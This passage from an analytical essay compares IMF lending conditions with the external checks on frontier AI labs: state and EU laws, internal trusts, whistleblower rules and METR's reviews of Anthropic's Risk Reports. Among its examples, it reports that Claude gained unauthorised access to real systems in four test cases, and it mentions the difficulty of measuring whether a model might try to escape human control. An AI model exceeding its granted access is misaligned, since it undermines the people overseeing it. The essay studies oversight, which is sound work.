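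A precise condition works much less well against someone who is determined to avoid the burden, because the number usually leaves something out. Using several measures helps, since a lab would find it harder to hold down perplexity, finished capability and research speed all at once. Letting an independent examiner overrule a figure that is technically correct but misleading also helps.

When nobody will impose the consequence, changing the order of events can do more than changing the wording. Suppose a release is worth 10 to a lab and finishing a safeguard costs it 4. If the lab may release first, it already has the 10 and would only lose 4 by finishing the safeguard. If it must finish the safeguard first, it gains 6 by doing the work and nothing otherwise, so it does the work. The safeguard can be defined the same way in both cases.

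Prior actions, which must be completed before a loan is paid out or a model is released, suit steps that a lab can complete and someone can check in advance, such as fixing a known jailbreak or installing security controls. They suit filters less well, because a lab can pass the check and later switch the filters off, as Anthropic accidentally did for its contractors, so filters need repeated checks. Prior actions also work poorly in emergencies. A government that is running out of foreign currency may not be able to wait for a new law, but a lab with a finished model can usually wait a few weeks and lose only revenue and some of its lead. In that respect, labs are better candidates for prior actions than most of the IMF's borrowers. However, the IMF holds the money until a borrower has acted, whereas a lab that sets its own conditions for a release can release the model without meeting them.

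## Who can refuse a lab a waiver?

A government that misses an IMF target has to ask the IMF for a waiver, and the IMF withholds the money while it decides. A lab writes its own condition, measures the result, judges whether it is good enough, and can amend the condition. If it wants to go ahead without a safeguard, it asks its own executives, and it already has the model. Several outside bodies can now make going ahead more awkward or expensive, but the lab doesn't need approval from any of them before a release.

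### Judging one's own case

The IMF's strictness comes mostly from its staff, because payments to a government stay frozen until it and the staff agree on a remedy. A lab that fails to persuade an outsider can usually release its model anyway.

Extra approvals inside the company help less than they seem to. Suppose a weak excuse has an even chance of convincing any one judge. If two judges must both agree and they decide independently, the excuse succeeds a quarter of the time. But if they share an employer, read the same internal report and want the same product to succeed, they will often make the same mistake, and the excuse could succeed close to half the time. Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a Risk Report, and their decisions are probably closer to the second case.

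A regulator separate from the lab can have its own biases, as the IMF's treatment of America's allies suggests. A government that wants its country's labs to stay ahead could easily become lenient with them.

Labs also face some pressure to be strict with themselves, much of it from people they want to hire. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says that after a few did so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit at Anthropic.

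Current employees can also put pressure on their lab. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter in summer 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The IMF's borrowers have no close equivalent, since finance ministry officials can't easily leave for a stricter government. But many lab employees own shares in their company, so their interests are mixed.

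Liability could do more, because it would make a lab pay for part of the harm it causes. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation, but that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it is worth. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could bear at most a tenth of the loss. In the earlier worked example, a judge who bore that small a share of the loss ignored even alarming evidence.

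Few dispute the pressure in the other direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

### Lasting harm and waiting rivals

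A government can usually repair the damage from a missed deficit target, so it makes sense for the IMF to accept corrective action afterwards. The IMF also lends in instalments, so it can be stricter about later ones if it was too generous at first. But a lab that publishes a model's weights, or loses them to a thief, can't get them back, and no corrective action would undo an engineered pandemic.

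Labs can reverse many of their releases. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly run their models on computers they control, so they can tighten a filter or withdraw access within hours. The case for requiring an outsider's approval in advance is therefore strongest for decisions that a lab can't take back, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

Competition between labs also complicates refusals. When one lab holds back a model, its competitors can win its customers and catch up, whereas Ghana gains nothing when the IMF withholds a payment from Togo. An outsider who could refuse waivers to only one lab might mostly shift the risk to other labs. This is a good reason to give any power of refusal to someone who oversees all the leading labs.

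It is a weaker reason for a country to wait for every other country to agree. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese labs would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal.

### What the laws allow

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

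The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company that just meets the revenue threshold takes in that much in about 18 hours, so the fine for a single violation is likely to be much smaller than the cost of delaying a major release.

SB 53 makes a lab's own safety framework legally binding, which gives the lab a reason to write one that is easy to satisfy. The lab can also change its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes any material change and its justification within 30 days. California can therefore punish a lab for ignoring its framework, but not for having a weak one or for loosening it before it would be violated. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex, the dispute was about what OpenAI's framework meant, and the state has announced no result.

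New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, in a much milder form than legislators passed in June 2025. The original bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the bill close to California's law. New York will still be stricter than California about incidents, which labs will have to report within 72 hours, and it is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee the labs.

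The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue (about eleven days' worth), whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026.

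The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives labs one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promise to proceed with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves, but have to explain them to the Commission's AI Office, which can object. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act still applies to companies that haven't signed.

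As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly fined a lab under these laws. This is weak evidence of leniency, since the laws are new and officials may have obtained changes in private, much as IMF staff settle most cases before the Board meets. Most fines would also come after the event. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from selling it elsewhere.

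### Trustees, directors and staff

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing the company has to a separate Board. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its greatest power is indirect, since Anthropic designed it to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors, who can replace the chief executive. According to Anthropic, the Trust gained its say over outside reviews only in April 2026.

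The Trust has much less power over individual release decisions. It can block a release only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors, and it can't veto changes to the policy. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, whereas a single IMF borrower could not change the powers of the IMF's Board.

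OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct power to halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit. OpenAI agreed to this with the attorneys general of Delaware and California when it restructured in October 2025. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, so it is still an internal check. It does not appear to have publicly stopped a release.

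Employees may be the first to notice when a lab breaks its own rules. Anthropic's policy lets them report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, they can take it to a member of the Board. The company must investigate promptly and update the Board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. It also promises not to retaliate or use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful when the wording is vague.

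SB 53 adds legal protection for employees who work on serious safety risks and report them to the authorities. Whistleblowers can't stop a release, though, and they can only report what they know. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with ordinary clearance access to its full Risk Reports, and now guarantees it to at least 200 people. The rest still get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth, which are fair reasons, but the change means fewer people can spot a misleading omission.

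Securities law provides a different kind of check. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can hold up a sale of shares until a company improves its disclosures. Both powers concern what investors know, so a company that accurately disclosed that it was taking an enormous risk with public safety would have met its duty to them.

### Who controls what reviewers publish?

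Outside reviewers can embarrass a lab by disagreeing with it, but the lab largely sets the terms for doing so. Anthropic's terms changed a great deal in autumn 2026. For a pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary and Anthropic could edit it, but METR signed off on the final text.

A stronger restriction applied to a review of how Anthropic had assessed the risk that its models would act harmfully. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback. This is reassuring, but even an unused veto can have an effect, because reviewers may soften a draft they fear the company will block.

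Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had already announced better terms for future work. It described giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to having bank examiners on site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

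OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

| Review | What the reviewers could examine | What the lab could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten working days with the model | Edit the summary |
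| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| METR on research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews with staff | Redact anything not already public, though METR could disclose that it had |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

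Losing the veto matters less if the lab still controls the evidence. Brinsa notes that in the November study, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. After Anthropic's redactions, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Even a British parliamentary committee could not see the full report. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the study on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

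The newsletter post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the labs socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

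Anthropic's policy bars formal reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there, but it doesn't mention friendship. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about both of the company's 2026 Risk Reports, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown. The point about authority is stronger, since METR would have little to review if Anthropic withdrew its access.

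Review can still change what a lab does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In May, METR (2026) also expected Anthropic to revise its public February Risk Report to reflect changes discussed in METR's updated review.

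Timing limits this influence. Under Anthropic's policy, the Board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the executives have approved it. Formal reviewers receive it within a week of the Board and the Trust, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, but has not committed to this.

Reviewers also lack agreed standards for judging safety, which better access won't fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that labs don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what counts as revenue. A reviewer of a Risk Report can often only offer a second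 opinion, and readers who can't see the evidence have to decide whose opinion to trust.

### The missing powers

Each part of the IMF's system has a rough counterpart among the checks on labs.

| At the IMF | Power over a borrower | Nearest check on a lab | What the check lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Board | Withholds the next payment | European Commission | A lab doesn't need its approval before a release |
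| Staff | Decline to support a request until the government agrees a remedy | Embedded evaluators | A lab can proceed without their support |
| Independent Evaluation Office | Publishes criticism of past lending, using internal files | METR's published reviews | The lab can withhold or redact the evidence |
| Public database of conditions | Lets outsiders compare targets with results | Risk Reports and system cards | Labs choose most of the measures and can change them |

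Labs are reviewed faster than the IMF. METR published its review of the August Risk Report in less than three months, whereas the IMF's evaluators reported on Argentina more than two years after its default. Early criticism is more useful because a lab can still act on it. The IMF's evaluation office cannot stop a loan, just as METR cannot stop a lab, but the IMF has a separate Board that decides whether to lend.

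The lack of a public database would probably be the easiest gap to fill. The IMF's database is incomplete, but researchers have used it to test whether the IMF favours particular governments. Labs could record each threshold, the date and result of each determination, the safeguard required, and any exception or amendment, without revealing how they train their models. Outsiders could then check much more easily whether exceptions tended to coincide with model releases.

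The hardest gap to fill is the power to make a lab wait. For now, no outside body has a clear standing power to forbid a lab from training a dangerous model or using it internally, or to stop the lab from loosening its own framework. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but SB 53 does not allow the state to refuse permission. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, testing and auditing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent evaluators.
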